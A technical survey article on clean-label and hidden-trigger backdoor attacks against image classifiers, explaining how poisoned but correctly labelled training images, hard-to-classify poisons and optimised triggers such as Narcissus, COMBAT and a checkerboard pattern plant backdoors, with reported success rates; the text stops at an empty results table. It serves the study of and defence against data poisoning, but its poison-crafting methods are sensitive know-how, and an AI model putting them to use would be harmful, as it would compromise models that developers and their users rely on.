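# Clean-Label and Hidden-Trigger Backdoor Attacks

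## Backdoors, poisoned training data and correct labels

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in a picture, a physical object or a phrase in a text. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means altering or adding a small number of training examples. In the earliest such attacks, the poisoned examples had wrong labels, and anyone who looked at them could see the mistake. A clean-label attack uses only poisoned examples whose labels a careful human would judge correct. A hidden-trigger attack also keeps the trigger out of the training data, so the model first receives it when the attacker activates the backdoor. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

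### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each class (bird, frog, airplane), and it predicts the class with the highest probability. Training starts from a set of labelled examples. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from each example's label, and the training algorithm uses gradient descent to search for parameters that make the average loss small. At each of thousands of steps, it takes a small random batch of examples, computes the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way.

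*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) points out that, with the usual loss functions, inputs the model gets wrong affect each update more than inputs it already gets right. An easy picture of a frog labelled "frog" barely changes the parameters, while a picture that the model cannot yet fit to its label keeps changing them until it can. A poisoner therefore wants examples that are hard to fit.

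A neural network computes its answer in layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before. The outputs of the second-to-last layer are the image's features, and the space they occupy is called feature space. InceptionV3, a widely used image network, represents every picture as a list of 2,048 features. Pictures with similar content tend to be close together in feature space even if their pixels differ a lot. The final layer then only has to draw a decision boundary, the surface that separates images the model labels "dog" from those it labels "fish". This surface is flat in feature space, although it is very convoluted in pixel space.

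Training from scratch sets all the parameters, so the model learns its features and the boundary together. Transfer learning adapts an existing model, often trained on a large public dataset, to a new task. The developer may adjust all its parameters a little (fine-tuning) or freeze most of the network and retrain only the last layer or layers. If the early layers are frozen and the original model is public, the attacker can compute exactly which features the victim's model will assign to any picture, and retraining only moves the boundary. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) found that a single poison rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average when they retrained only the last layer. When they retrained every layer, fifty poisons hardly rotated it, because the network adjusted its features instead.

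### The mislabelled backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack that later work treats as standard. The attacker picks some training images at random, stamps the trigger on copies of them, labels the copies as the target class (the class that the attacker wants the model to predict), and adds them to the training set. In the paper's best-known experiment, the trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, placed on a stop sign, and the target class was "speed limit". Across three different stickers, the backdoored models classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without poisoned data. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified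 it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Turner and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes of 5,000 each, and found that 75 mislabelled images were enough to plant a working backdoor. This fits how gradient descent handles hard examples. A frog labelled "bird" has a high loss as long as the model relies on the frog's features, and learning the stamped pattern is an easy way to reduce that loss.

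The same high loss helps reveal the poisons. Turner and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, then used it to score a training set in which 100 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. Among the 300 images with the highest loss, they found about 20 of the poisons, visibly mislabelled. This method missed about 80 poisons, but a reviewer who finds twenty frogs labelled "bird", all with the same black-and-white pattern in one corner, hardly needs to see the rest to recognise the attack.

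### Four attacks that are easy to confuse

An attacker who uses only correct labels can still choose whether to use a trigger and, if so, whether to put it in the training data. The table compares these choices with the standard attack.

| Attack | Labels of the poisons | Trigger in the training data | What happens at test time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dirty-label backdoor | Wrong | Yes | Attacker adds the trigger to an input |
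| Clean-label backdoor, visible trigger | Correct | Yes | Attacker adds the trigger to an input |
| Clean-label backdoor, hidden trigger | Correct | No | Attacker adds the trigger to an input |
| Targeted poisoning, clean-label form | Correct | No trigger exists | Model misclassifies one input chosen in advance, unaltered |

"Visible" in the table means only that the training images contain the trigger, however faint. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), for instance, concerns triggers that a human eye would miss, but they count as visible here because the poisoned images contain them. The same paper defines clean-label attacks as those that insert a trigger into target-class images and leave the labels unchanged. That definition covers most of the field but excludes hidden-trigger attacks, whose poisoned images contain no trigger. Other work classes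 hidden-trigger attacks as clean-label. *Checkerboard* (2026), for example, proposes a new clean-label trigger and compares it with ten earlier clean-label attacks, including hidden-trigger ones.

Much of the early clean-label work is targeted poisoning, which differs from the other attacks in aiming at a single test image. The attacker picks the image, such as a photograph of a certain person, and poisons the training data so that the trained model misclassifies it. Shafahi and colleagues describe their target as gaining a "backdoor" into the wrong class, but their attack has no reusable trigger and doesn't carry over to other images.

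A "clean-image" attack is nearly the reverse of a clean-label attack. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) defines it as one in which the attacker changes labels and leaves every image untouched, so it counts as dirty-label. In this scenario, a company collects its own images and pays outside annotators, one of whom is malicious, to label them. The annotator cannot add anything to the images, so the trigger has to be something that already occurs in some of them. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, trained a generative model to find such natural variation, for example in background colour, and relabelled the images that showed it most strongly. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded 97.9% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

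### Success rate, poison budget and perturbation bound

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate. Write f for the trained model, T(x) for the input x with the trigger added, y for the true class of x and t for the target class. Turner and colleagues define the rate as a conditional probability:

Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class. Inputs from the target class are excluded because, if the target class is "bird", a picture of a bird that the model labels "bird" is not a success for the attacker. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), instead defines the rate over all test inputs. Under that definition, a perfect model with no backdoor would score 10% on a test set with ten equally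 common classes, when it should score zero. Some experiments count only inputs from a single source class, the one the attacker wants the model to misclassify. The stop-sign figures of Gu and colleagues are calculated this way, so they do not measure how the same models classify a warning sign with a sticker on it.

The poison budget, the number of training examples the attacker may alter, causes more confusion. Clean-label poisons usually come from the target class, so many authors state the budget as a share of that class, while others use the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, 300 poisons are 6% of one class and 0.6% of the training set, so a reader who compares "6%" in one paper with "0.6%" in another may see a tenfold difference where there is none. Turner and colleagues use both measures in a single paper, giving 75 poisons as 0.15% when they reproduce the mislabelled attack and as 1.5%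 when they test their own. Xu and colleagues divide by the number of images outside the target class, so their 0.5% on CIFAR-10 is 225 images out of 45,000. Because the denominators differ, the number of poisons is often the safest figure to compare.

The perturbation bound limits how much the attacker may change each poisoned image. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a common rule, called an ℓ∞ bound, allows each value to change by at most a set number of steps, such as 16. An ℓ2 bound instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to others. Turner and colleagues allow an ℓ2 change of up to 300. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this amounts to between five and six steps per value if the attacker spreads the change evenly. Both bounds are proxies for whether a person would still agree with the label, so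 Turner and colleagues also inspected the images. They found that stronger perturbations made the attack more effective but the labels less believable, and they chose a limit at which every picture they inspected still matched its label.

### What the attacker controls

Gu and colleagues assume an attacker with extensive control over the model. The victim either pays the attacker to train it or downloads one the attacker has already trained. The attacker can alter the data, the labels, the training settings or even the finished parameters. The victim's only safeguard is to check accuracy on held-out images, and a backdoored model passes that check.

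A clean-label attacker controls far less. The victim trains the model, and someone the attacker cannot influence may assign the labels. The attacker only adds some examples to the training data. Shafahi and colleagues suggest leaving poisoned images on the web until a data-collecting bot picks them up. They also imagine a retailer who wants a competitor's email to be marked as spam and contributes to the filter's training data by sending people email. In both cases, the attack would still work if an honest reviewer labeled every poisoned example as it appears.

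Research on these attacks often assumes that the attacker knows a lot about the victim's model. In their main experiments, Turner and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training procedure and has access to similar data. Shafahi and colleagues assume no knowledge of the training data but full knowledge of the pre-trained model and its parameters. That is reasonable when the victim starts from a well-known public network, but much less so otherwise. An attacker without such knowledge has to build a surrogate for the victim's model and hope that poisons made for one work on the other. Unlike targeted poisoning, a backdoor attack also requires access to the input at test time, for example to put a sticker on a road sign.

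Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) observe in their survey, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, that dataset builders let outsiders supply data by collecting it from anonymous and unverified sources. Their examples include the manipulation of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, possible malware inside files of the ImageNet picture collection, and attacks on commercial spam filters. None of these is a clean-label backdoor, but they show that outsiders can get material into training data. Doing so is the main practical obstacle for an attacker who needs no control over labels or training.

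### Where the term comes from

The restriction to correct labels began in theoretical work. In 1985 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant described a setting in which each training example has a fixed probability p of coming under an adversary's control, and the adversary can replace it with anything. In a 2017 paper on tampering with cryptographic algorithms and learners, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody kept the probability but forbade wrong labels. The adversary could substitute only examples that honest sampling might have produced. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody called such attacks "defensible", because nobody could prove in court that the data was not honest.

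They showed that this adversary can raise the error of any deterministic learner on a test example chosen in advance, provided the learner already had some chance of getting it wrong. The guaranteed damage was modest, since doubling a 10% chance of error requires access to each training example with a probability of about 56%. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017), a follow-up from the same year, showed how much weaker an attacker becomes when labels must stay correct. In a two-class problem, an adversary who can tamper with about half the examples and mislabel them at will can make the training set worthless. If the labels must be correct and chance decides which examples the adversary may change, it is still possible to learn a generally accurate model for any access probability p below 1, as long as some available model fits the clean data perfectly.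 That guarantee no longer holds if the adversary can see the examples before choosing which to replace.

Shafahi and colleagues introduced the name "clean-label" in 2018. They cited this theory but built a practical attack on real images and neural networks, which in the easiest setting needed only one poisoned image per target. They also changed the test for a correct label. The theorists required the label to equal the true value of a mathematical function, while Shafahi and colleagues required it to look right to an expert. These requirements can differ, since a frog image overlaid with computed noise still looks like a frog to any viewer, but no camera would have produced that exact picture.

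Later authors list "plausible" and "defensible" as early names for the idea, but "plausible" came a few months after "clean-label". *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) calls an adversary plausible if every label in the tampered training set is correct. It proves a much stronger result than the earlier ones. If a learner trained on m examples has a probability ε of misclassifying a chosen input, some plausible adversary can raise that probability to 1 − γ by replacing at most √(m · ln(1/(εγ))) examples. For 50,000 examples and a 1% initial chance of error, about 680 replacements, or 1.4% of the set, are enough to raise that chance to 99%. The proof assumes that the adversary has seen the entire training set, and it shows that suitable replacements exist without giving a practical way to find them. A month later, two of the same authors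 presented an efficient tampering algorithm in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018).

None of these attacks on learners used a trigger. They aimed to make the model err on one input chosen in advance or, in some theoretical work, to make it less accurate overall. In 2019, Turner and colleagues extended the correct-label restriction to backdoors under another name, "label-consistent", and found that stamping a trigger on correctly labelled pictures does very little by itself.

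## Making images hard to classify so that the model learns the trigger

The obvious way to build a clean-label backdoor, running the standard attack on the target class alone, mostly failed when Turner and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10. The attacker stamps the trigger on pictures of birds, for example, and keeps the label "bird", hoping that the model will associate the trigger with the label. Turner and colleagues tested each of the ten classes as the target. The attack was ineffective with fewer than 300 stamped images. Even with 1,250, a quarter of the target class, its success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. The standard attack with wrong labels had worked with 75 images.

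The stamped birds still look like birds, so the model can classify them by their ordinary features and gains little from using the trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore alter each picture before stamping it, so that the bird is harder for a model to recognise but not for a person. The trigger then becomes the easiest way for the model to get the label right.

### Why easy images teach the model so little about the trigger

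Take a simplified model that only separates the target class from everything else. Its score for a picture is

s = a + w·b

where a is the contribution of the picture's own features, b is 1 if the picture carries the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight of the trigger. The attacker wants w to be large. The model converts the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the picture belongs to the target class, and the logistic loss on a picture with that label is L = −ln p. The derivative with respect to w is

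∂L/∂w = −(1 − p)·b

Each gradient step therefore raises w in proportion to 1 − p, and only the stamped pictures contribute, because b is 0 for all the others. For a stamped bird to which the model already gives a probability of 0.98, this factor is 0.02. If the attacker alters the same bird so that the model gives it only 0.20, the factor is 0.80, forty times as large. With ten classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the same factor scales each stamped picture's effect on the weight that connects the trigger to the label.

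The pull on w also weakens as the model assigns the poison a higher probability of being in the target class, so easy and hard images lead to very different final weights. Suppose that training continues until this probability reaches 0.99 for each poison and that, for simplicity, only w changes. Adding w to the score multiplies the odds of the target class, p/(1 − p), by e^w. The table shows the final w for one easy and one hard poison, and the effect of each w on a test image from another class. Without the trigger, the model would give this test image a probability of 0.02 of being in the target class.

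| | Easy poison | Hard poison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the correct label at the start | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| First pull on the trigger's weight | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Factor by which the trigger must multiply the odds to reach 0.99 | 2 | 396 |
| Probability of the target class for the test picture with the trigger | 0.04 | 0.89 |

The easy poison leaves a trigger that barely affects the test picture, while the hard one leaves a working backdoor.

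In a real network, a and w change together, and thousands of clean birds keep improving the features that go into a. This makes the attack harder because the stamped birds become easier to recognise as training goes on. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the general effect without mentioning backdoors. When a network learns one feature faster than the others, the examples with that feature soon have little loss left, so they stop supplying the gradient needed to learn their other features. In one demonstration, the paper trained a small network to separate two groups of points in a plane. Once a slight shift made it just possible to separate the groups by horizontal position alone, the network ignored vertical position almost entirely. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common forms of regularisation did not change this. The paper's proof covers only a simplified, nearly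 linear network with two classes and two interacting features, but the researchers also observed the effect in ordinary image classifiers.

When a bird image is stamped with a trigger, the model learns the bird's own features quickly and, as a result, barely learns the trigger. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) reports the same failure for triggers that differ from one image to the next, and attributes it partly to "antagonistic effects" of the images' true features.

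### Interpolation in a generative model

Turner and colleagues made their images hard to classify in two ways. One uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator, G, turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic picture. Latent vectors that are close together usually produce similar pictures. If one vector produces a frog and another a horse, the vectors on the line between them produce pictures that change gradually from frog to horse. Averaging the pixels of the two pictures would only show one animal faintly on top of the other.

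The attacker starts with a picture x₁ from the target class and a picture x₂ from some other class, and looks for the latent vectors that reproduce them best:

zᵢ = argmin over z of ‖xᵢ − G(z)‖₂

Turner and colleagues did this with 1,000 steps of gradient descent on z. They then generated a picture part of the way from x₁ to x₂,

x = G((1 − τ)·z₁ + τ·z₂)

stamped the trigger on it and gave it the label of x₁. Here τ is the fraction of the distance travelled, as in the paper's figures. (The formula printed in the paper has τ and 1 − τ the other way round.)

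In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of the same work, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry compared four values of τ with "deer" as the target class. Below 0.2, the attack did about as well as plain stamping. At 0.2 and 0.3, it did much better with 300 poisons. They chose 0.2 because images up to that value usually still matched their labels. The GAN could not reproduce the originals exactly, so even the images at τ = 0 look different from the original photographs, and many of the interpolated ones are heavily distorted. CIFAR-10 already contains many poor-quality images, and Turner and colleagues argue that a few more would not attract much attention.

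### Adversarial perturbation

The other method changes the pixels directly. In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a barely perceptible change to an image can make a network misclassify it. They found such changes by maximising the network's prediction error. Ordinary training holds the images fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, whereas an adversarial perturbation holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. For a picture x with label y and a trained model with parameters θ, the attacker looks for

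x_adv = argmax of L(x′, y, θ) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

where ε is the perturbation bound and p indicates whether the bound is of the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ kind.

The standard algorithm is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write for the ℓ∞ bound as

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y, θ)) )

At each step, the algorithm computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, moves every value by α in that direction, and then applies the projection Π, which brings any value outside the permitted range back to its edge. With an ℓ2 bound, the step follows the gradient, rescaled to a fixed length. The search isn't guaranteed to find the permitted image with the highest loss, but Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and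 ended with very similar losses each time, so an attacker doesn't need a lucky starting point. Turner and colleagues ran 100 steps of length 1.5ε/100, which is enough to reach the bound and then keep searching along it.

Attackers normally use such perturbations at test time, against a trained model. Here the victim has not yet trained the model, so the attacker must compute the perturbations on a separate one. This works because adversarial perturbations often transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one network could also fool another trained on a different part of the dataset. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) summarises later work that links transfer to how closely the perturbation aligns with the models' weights and to how complex the models are.

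For the separate model, Turner and colleagues used an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues developed as a defence, trains a model on adversarially perturbed images instead of the originals. Large perturbations computed against such a model tend to look like features of another class, while those computed against an ordinary model look more like noise. The earlier version of their paper compared the two kinds of model. They gave similar results at the ℓ2 bound of 300 used in the main experiments, but the difference was large at 600.

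### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiments used 20, 75, 300, 1,250 or 5,000 poisoned images, which is 0.4%, 1.5%, 6%, 25% or 100% of one class. The trigger was a three-by-three-pixel black-and-white pattern in the bottom-right corner. At first, Turner and colleagues trained without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly shifting and flipping the training images.

With 75 adversarially perturbed poisons, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time on half of the classes. Larger perturbations worked better, but they were easier to see. For the airplane class, 75 poisons gave a success rate above 70% when the ℓ2 bound was 600 or 1,200, while the rate for plain stamping with the same number of images stayed near zero. At a bound of 600, a few of the images seemed to show a different class, and at 1,200 the distortion was obvious. GAN interpolation also beat plain stamping on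 most classes, but by a smaller margin.

The poisoned models were as accurate on clean images as ordinary ones, about 87% without data augmentation and 92% with it, except when all 5,000 pictures of the target class carried the trigger. In that case, the model relied completely on the trigger and misclassified every clean picture of that class, which lowered overall accuracy by up to ten percentage points. Any routine test would reveal such a backdoor, so the attacker has to leave part of the class clean.

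Because a black-and-white square in the corner is easy to see, Turner and colleagues replaced it with a fainter version, which adds a fixed amount to the image's pixels where the pattern is white and subtracts the same amount where it is black. They tried amounts of 16, 32 and 64 on the 0 to 255 scale, with "dog" as the target class. None of the faint triggers worked with 75 poisoned images, but all of them worked with 300 or more. At those higher numbers, stronger triggers did better, though the fully visible one was barely better than the one at 64.

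Data augmentation was a more serious obstacle. A random crop can remove a pattern in one corner, and a flip moves it to the other side, so the one-corner trigger had a success rate near zero on almost every class. Turner and colleagues then put the pattern in all four corners, so that at least one copy survives every crop, and mirrored it so that the corners look the same after a flip. On the frog class, this trigger succeeded more than 80% of the time with 300 or more poisoned images. Without augmentation, the one-corner and four-corner triggers did about equally well, so the improvement doesn't come from covering more pixels. Augmentation also made the four-corner attack stronger. Turner and colleagues suggest that a model which must also recognise shifted and flipped images has a harder task and therefore relies more on the trigger, but they did not test this explanation separately.

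The attacker can also use a faint trigger in the training data and a strong one at test time. In the final experiment, the training images carried the four-corner pattern at an amount of 16. In every case where this faint pattern succeeded at least 20% of the time, the fully visible version succeeded almost 100% of the time. In the simplified model above, a stronger trigger makes b larger, so the same weight w adds more to the score. Measuring success with only the faint trigger would therefore underestimate the danger when nobody inspects the inputs at test time.

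Turner and colleagues also tested an attacker who did not know the victim's architecture and had no access to its training data. This attacker trained a VGG network on 50,000 pictures from CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes but different images, and computed the perturbations on that network. Perturbations transfer comparatively badly between VGG and the victim's type of network, in both directions. The attack was weaker but still worked much better than stamping alone. An attacker with no generative model can instead mix the pixels of two photographs, which also worked better than stamping alone, though not as well as the GAN.

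### Testing the explanation

If hard images work because the model relies on the trigger, then a trained model should fail on the poisoned images it was trained on when the trigger is removed. Turner and colleagues checked this throughout training. With the trigger in place, the loss on the poisoned images was about the same as on clean images, and often much lower. Without the trigger, it stayed high to the end of training, even though the model was accurate on ordinary test images. So the model had never learned to recognise the poisoned images by their content. Nor had it memorised them or learned to treat the perturbation itself as a sign of the target class, because in either case the loss would have fallen without the trigger too.

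Making images hard to classify is not enough, however. Turner and colleagues added random noise to pictures of dogs before stamping them with the trigger, at standard deviations from 1 to 256. A little noise made the attack more effective, but a lot made it much less effective, even though heavy noise makes a dog extremely hard to recognise. They explain that a picture with no recognisable content contains no evidence against the target class, so the model can get the label right by giving the trigger only a modest weight. That weight is too small at test time, when the trigger has to outweigh the features of a clearly visible horse.

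In the simplified model, a featureless poison starts at a target-class probability of 0.5, and the trigger has to multiply its odds by 99 to reach 0.99. A poison that resembles a horse might start at 0.02, which requires a factor of about 4,850. For a clear test picture with a target-class probability of 0.001, adding the trigger learned from the featureless poison raises the probability to 0.09, while adding the one learned from the horse-like poison raises it to 0.83.

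This would also explain the weaker results of the GAN method, whose images tend to be blurry, while adversarial perturbations add features of a wrong class. But the result of the noise experiment has another possible explanation. Heavy noise is so unusual in this dataset that the model might use the noise itself to recognise the target class, making the trigger redundant. Turner and colleagues measured the loss without the trigger only for adversarially perturbed poisons, so they cannot rule this out for the noisy ones.

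### Images that are hard to begin with

A more direct test of the mechanism is to leave the pictures as they are and stamp only those that a model already finds difficult. Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2025), in *Wicked Oddities*, did this for an attacker who has images of the target class and nothing else. They passed each image through a publicly available pre-trained network to get its features, and scored it by its average distance from its 50 nearest neighbours in the same class:

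s(x) = (1/k) · Σ d(x, xᵢ), with k = 50 and d = 1 − cosine similarity

An airplane with a high score looks unlike other airplanes. Stamping a small patch on 250, 500 and 1,000 randomly chosen airplanes gave success rates of 31%, 45% and 78% on ResNet18, a common image network. With the same numbers of high-scoring airplanes, the rates were 86%, 92% and 99%. The contrast was sharpest with only 25 poisoned images and an optimised trigger, where the success rate was 13% using easy images, 56% using random ones and 90% using hard ones. Since the images are not perturbed apart from the trigger, the difference must come from the choice of images.

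Selection helped much less on a set of traffic signs, where the same patch's success rate rose from about 6% to between 10% and 18%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this dataset is very different from the photographs used to train the feature network and that its classes vary greatly in size.

In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured an image's difficulty by counting how many times the model forgot it, or stopped classifying it correctly, during a trial training run. With 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, adding the trigger to the most often forgotten images raised the success rate from 37% to 72%, and also favouring images that the model confused with several different classes raised it to 82%. This fits the idea that the model has to learn to let the trigger override competing evidence, since at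 test time the attacker wants the trigger to work on images from all nine other classes.

These later experiments also complicate the original finding that plain stamping fails. Nguyen and colleagues reached a 78% success rate with 1,000 random airplanes, while Turner and colleagues got above 50% for only one class with 1,250 images. The two studies used different networks and training procedures, and Nguyen and colleagues tested only one CIFAR-10 class as the target. Results for random stamping vary even within a single paper. Wu and colleagues report 37% in one comparison, 20% in another with the same number of poisons, and 19% in a third with three times as many. In that third comparison, choosing forgotten images raised the rate to 53%, again a gain of about 34 points. The advantage of hard images is therefore better established than the success rate of plain stamping, which an attacker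 could not predict without trying it on a similar model.

### The trigger is still in the training images

Correct labels remove the most obvious sign of tampering, but every poisoned image in these attacks still carries the trigger in the same place. Anyone who notices the pattern in several images of one class can identify the poisoned images and knows what to look for at test time. Reducing the trigger's contrast helps only up to a point. Turner and colleagues consider their faintest poisoned images benign-looking and close to the original photographs. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Sleeper Agent*. They describe the patches as clearly visible even when partly transparent, and say that the attack fails once the patches are faint enough to go unnoticed.

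## Triggers optimised to stand for the target class

An attacker can also leave the bird easy to recognise and look for a trigger that a model will learn anyway. Arbitrary patterns make poor triggers of this kind. In *NARCISSUS*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) put fixed triggers on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, with and without first making the images harder to recognise. They had to poison about 70% of the target class to get attack success rates above 90%, and by then the models' accuracy on clean images of that class had fallen from 94% to around 85%.

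Early attempts to find a better pattern spread the trigger over the whole image. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a faint sine wave. *UltraClean* (2023), a paper on defences, writes the change to the pixel in row i and column j as

Δ · sin(2π·j·f/m)

where m is the number of columns, f the number of waves across the picture and Δ their strength. On traffic signs, Barni and colleagues used f = 6 and Δ = 20, which gives six soft vertical stripes, up to 20 steps lighter or darker than the original. In a later test on CIFAR-10 by Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *COMBAT*, the sine wave succeeded 69% of the time at strength 25, but only with 2,500 poisons, half of the target class. In 2020, Liu, Ma and colleagues disguised the trigger as a reflection, like the one a window leaves in a photograph. Yu, Liu and colleagues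 (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, tested it with 500 poisons and got 90% at its original strength, but 54% when they limited the change to 16 steps per pixel value.

### A pattern that counts as evidence for the class

Barni and Liu picked their patterns by hand, and neither pattern is related to the target class. Zeng and colleagues argue that this is why such attacks need so many poisoned samples. Their attack, Narcissus, computes a pattern that already makes a model more likely to predict the target class.

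The attacker needs pictures of the target class, a general idea of the task and some public images of roughly the same kind. They don't need images from the other classes, a list of those classes or knowledge of the victim model's architecture. Someone who contributes photographs of their own face to a face-recognition dataset is in this position.

The attacker first trains a surrogate model on the public images, then fine-tunes it for five passes on the target-class images. To attack CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues used Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and made sure that no class appeared in both sets. With the surrogate fixed, the attacker looks for a single pattern δ to add to every target-class image x:

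δ* = argmin of Σ L(f_sur(x + δ), t) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f_sur is the surrogate, t the target class and L the loss. The search again uses projected gradient descent, this time with 1,000 steps and a bound of 16/255, but each step averages the gradient over a batch of birds because they all share one pattern. This pattern lowers the loss on the correct label, whereas Turner and colleagues' perturbations raise it. Adding the pattern to bird images increases the probability the surrogate assigns to "bird", and the attacker hopes that adding it to a truck will do the same.

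Finally, the attacker adds δ to a few randomly chosen target-class images, and at test time adds a version three times as strong to the input. With 25 poisoned bird images, 0.05% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the attack's success rate was 97.4%. No other clean-label attack that Zeng and colleagues ran with 25 images exceeded 6%. On Tiny-ImageNet, 50 poisoned bullfrog images (also 0.05%) gave a success rate of 85.8%, and on a set of celebrity faces, three poisoned images gave 99.9%. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than half a percentage point in all three cases. The surrogate's architecture mattered little, as nine pairings of surrogate and victim gave success rates between 82% and 100%.

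The magnified trigger explains much of this. Huynh and colleagues ran Narcissus with 25 poisons and the same bound of 16/255, but did not magnify the trigger at test time, and the success rate was 48%. An attacker who must also get past a check on inputs should expect a rate closer to 48%.

The attack's success is also odd, because a poison that a model classifies confidently produces little gradient. That is why stamping the trigger on easy bird images fails, and Narcissus makes its poisons even easier to classify. Zeng and colleagues say that δ points towards the inside of the target class, a direction that depends mostly on the target-class images and little on a particular model's decision boundaries. That would explain why the pattern transfers between models, but not why a model learns so much from 25 easy examples.

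### Training the trigger and the model together

Narcissus computes its trigger on a model that has never trained on poisoned data, although the victim will have. Huynh and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem: the best trigger depends on the victim model, which in turn depends on the trigger. Their attack, COMBAT, trains both at once. A generator network takes in an image x and produces a faint pattern for it, which gives a triggered image G(x), and a surrogate classifier f plays the victim. The training alternates between two updates:

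1. The surrogate takes a training step on a batch of images in which some of the target-class images carry the current trigger, as the victim's would.
2. The generator takes a step that makes the surrogate more likely to assign triggered images of every class to the target class.

The second update minimises, for each image x with true class y,

L(f(G(x)), t) + 0.8 · L(h(G(x)), y) + 0.02 · (size of the trigger)

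The middle term requires another classifier, h, trained only on clean data, to still classify the triggered image correctly. Without this term, the generator produces ordinary adversarial noise, which fools any similar classifier whether or not its training data was poisoned. When Huynh and colleagues left the term out, the trigger succeeded 91% of the time on a model trained on clean data and 95% on a poisoned one, so the poisoning contributed almost nothing. With the term, the figures were 7% and 98%. Testing on a clean model is a useful control for any optimised trigger, since a high success rate on the poisoned model alone doesn't show that the model has a backdoor. Narcissus seems to pass this test, as Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of 0.44% for an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model.

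COMBAT reached 98% with a bound of 10/255 and a poison budget of 5% of the training set, which on CIFAR-10 is half of the target class. With 25 poisons and a bound of 16/255, it reached 72% with no magnification. The attack usually transferred to victims with other architectures, at rates above 80%, but it reached only 23% on a transformer trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attacker needs images from every class to train the surrogate, a requirement Narcissus avoids.

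### A pattern derived without any data

*Checkerboard*, from May 2026, needs neither a surrogate nor data. Its trigger makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and slightly darker. The argument for this pattern is based on how much it stands out, not on any resemblance to the target class.

Suppose that the attacker adds the same pattern εδ to every image, where each value of δ lies between −1 and 1. This shifts the average image by εδ and leaves the spread of the images, described by their covariance matrix Σ, as it was. To measure how visible the shift is against natural variation, project all the images onto some direction w and divide the squared distance between the two averages by the sum of the two variances. This is the Fisher discriminant ratio. For the best choice of w it equals

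(ε²/2) · δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

The inverse Σ⁻¹ is large in directions where natural images vary little, so the best trigger changes images in ways that rarely occur naturally.

The attacker doesn't know Σ, but neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. The paper therefore replaces Σ⁻¹ with a generic model of smooth images and uses the same pattern in all three colour channels. The quantity to maximise becomes

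u · Σ(δᵢ − δⱼ)² + v · Σδᵢ²

where the first sum runs over all pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours, the second over all pixels, and u and v are any positive numbers. No squared difference can exceed 4 and no square can exceed 1. A checkerboard reaches both limits everywhere, because every neighbour of a light square is dark. It is the only pattern that does, apart from its own negative, and the values of u and v make no difference. That leaves nothing to estimate or tune.

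The proof shows that the checkerboard is the most distinctive pattern under this model of images. It does not cover whether a network will learn the pattern, so the paper tests this by comparing eight patterns on CIFAR-10, each with 20 poisons and a bound of 10/255.

| Pattern | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
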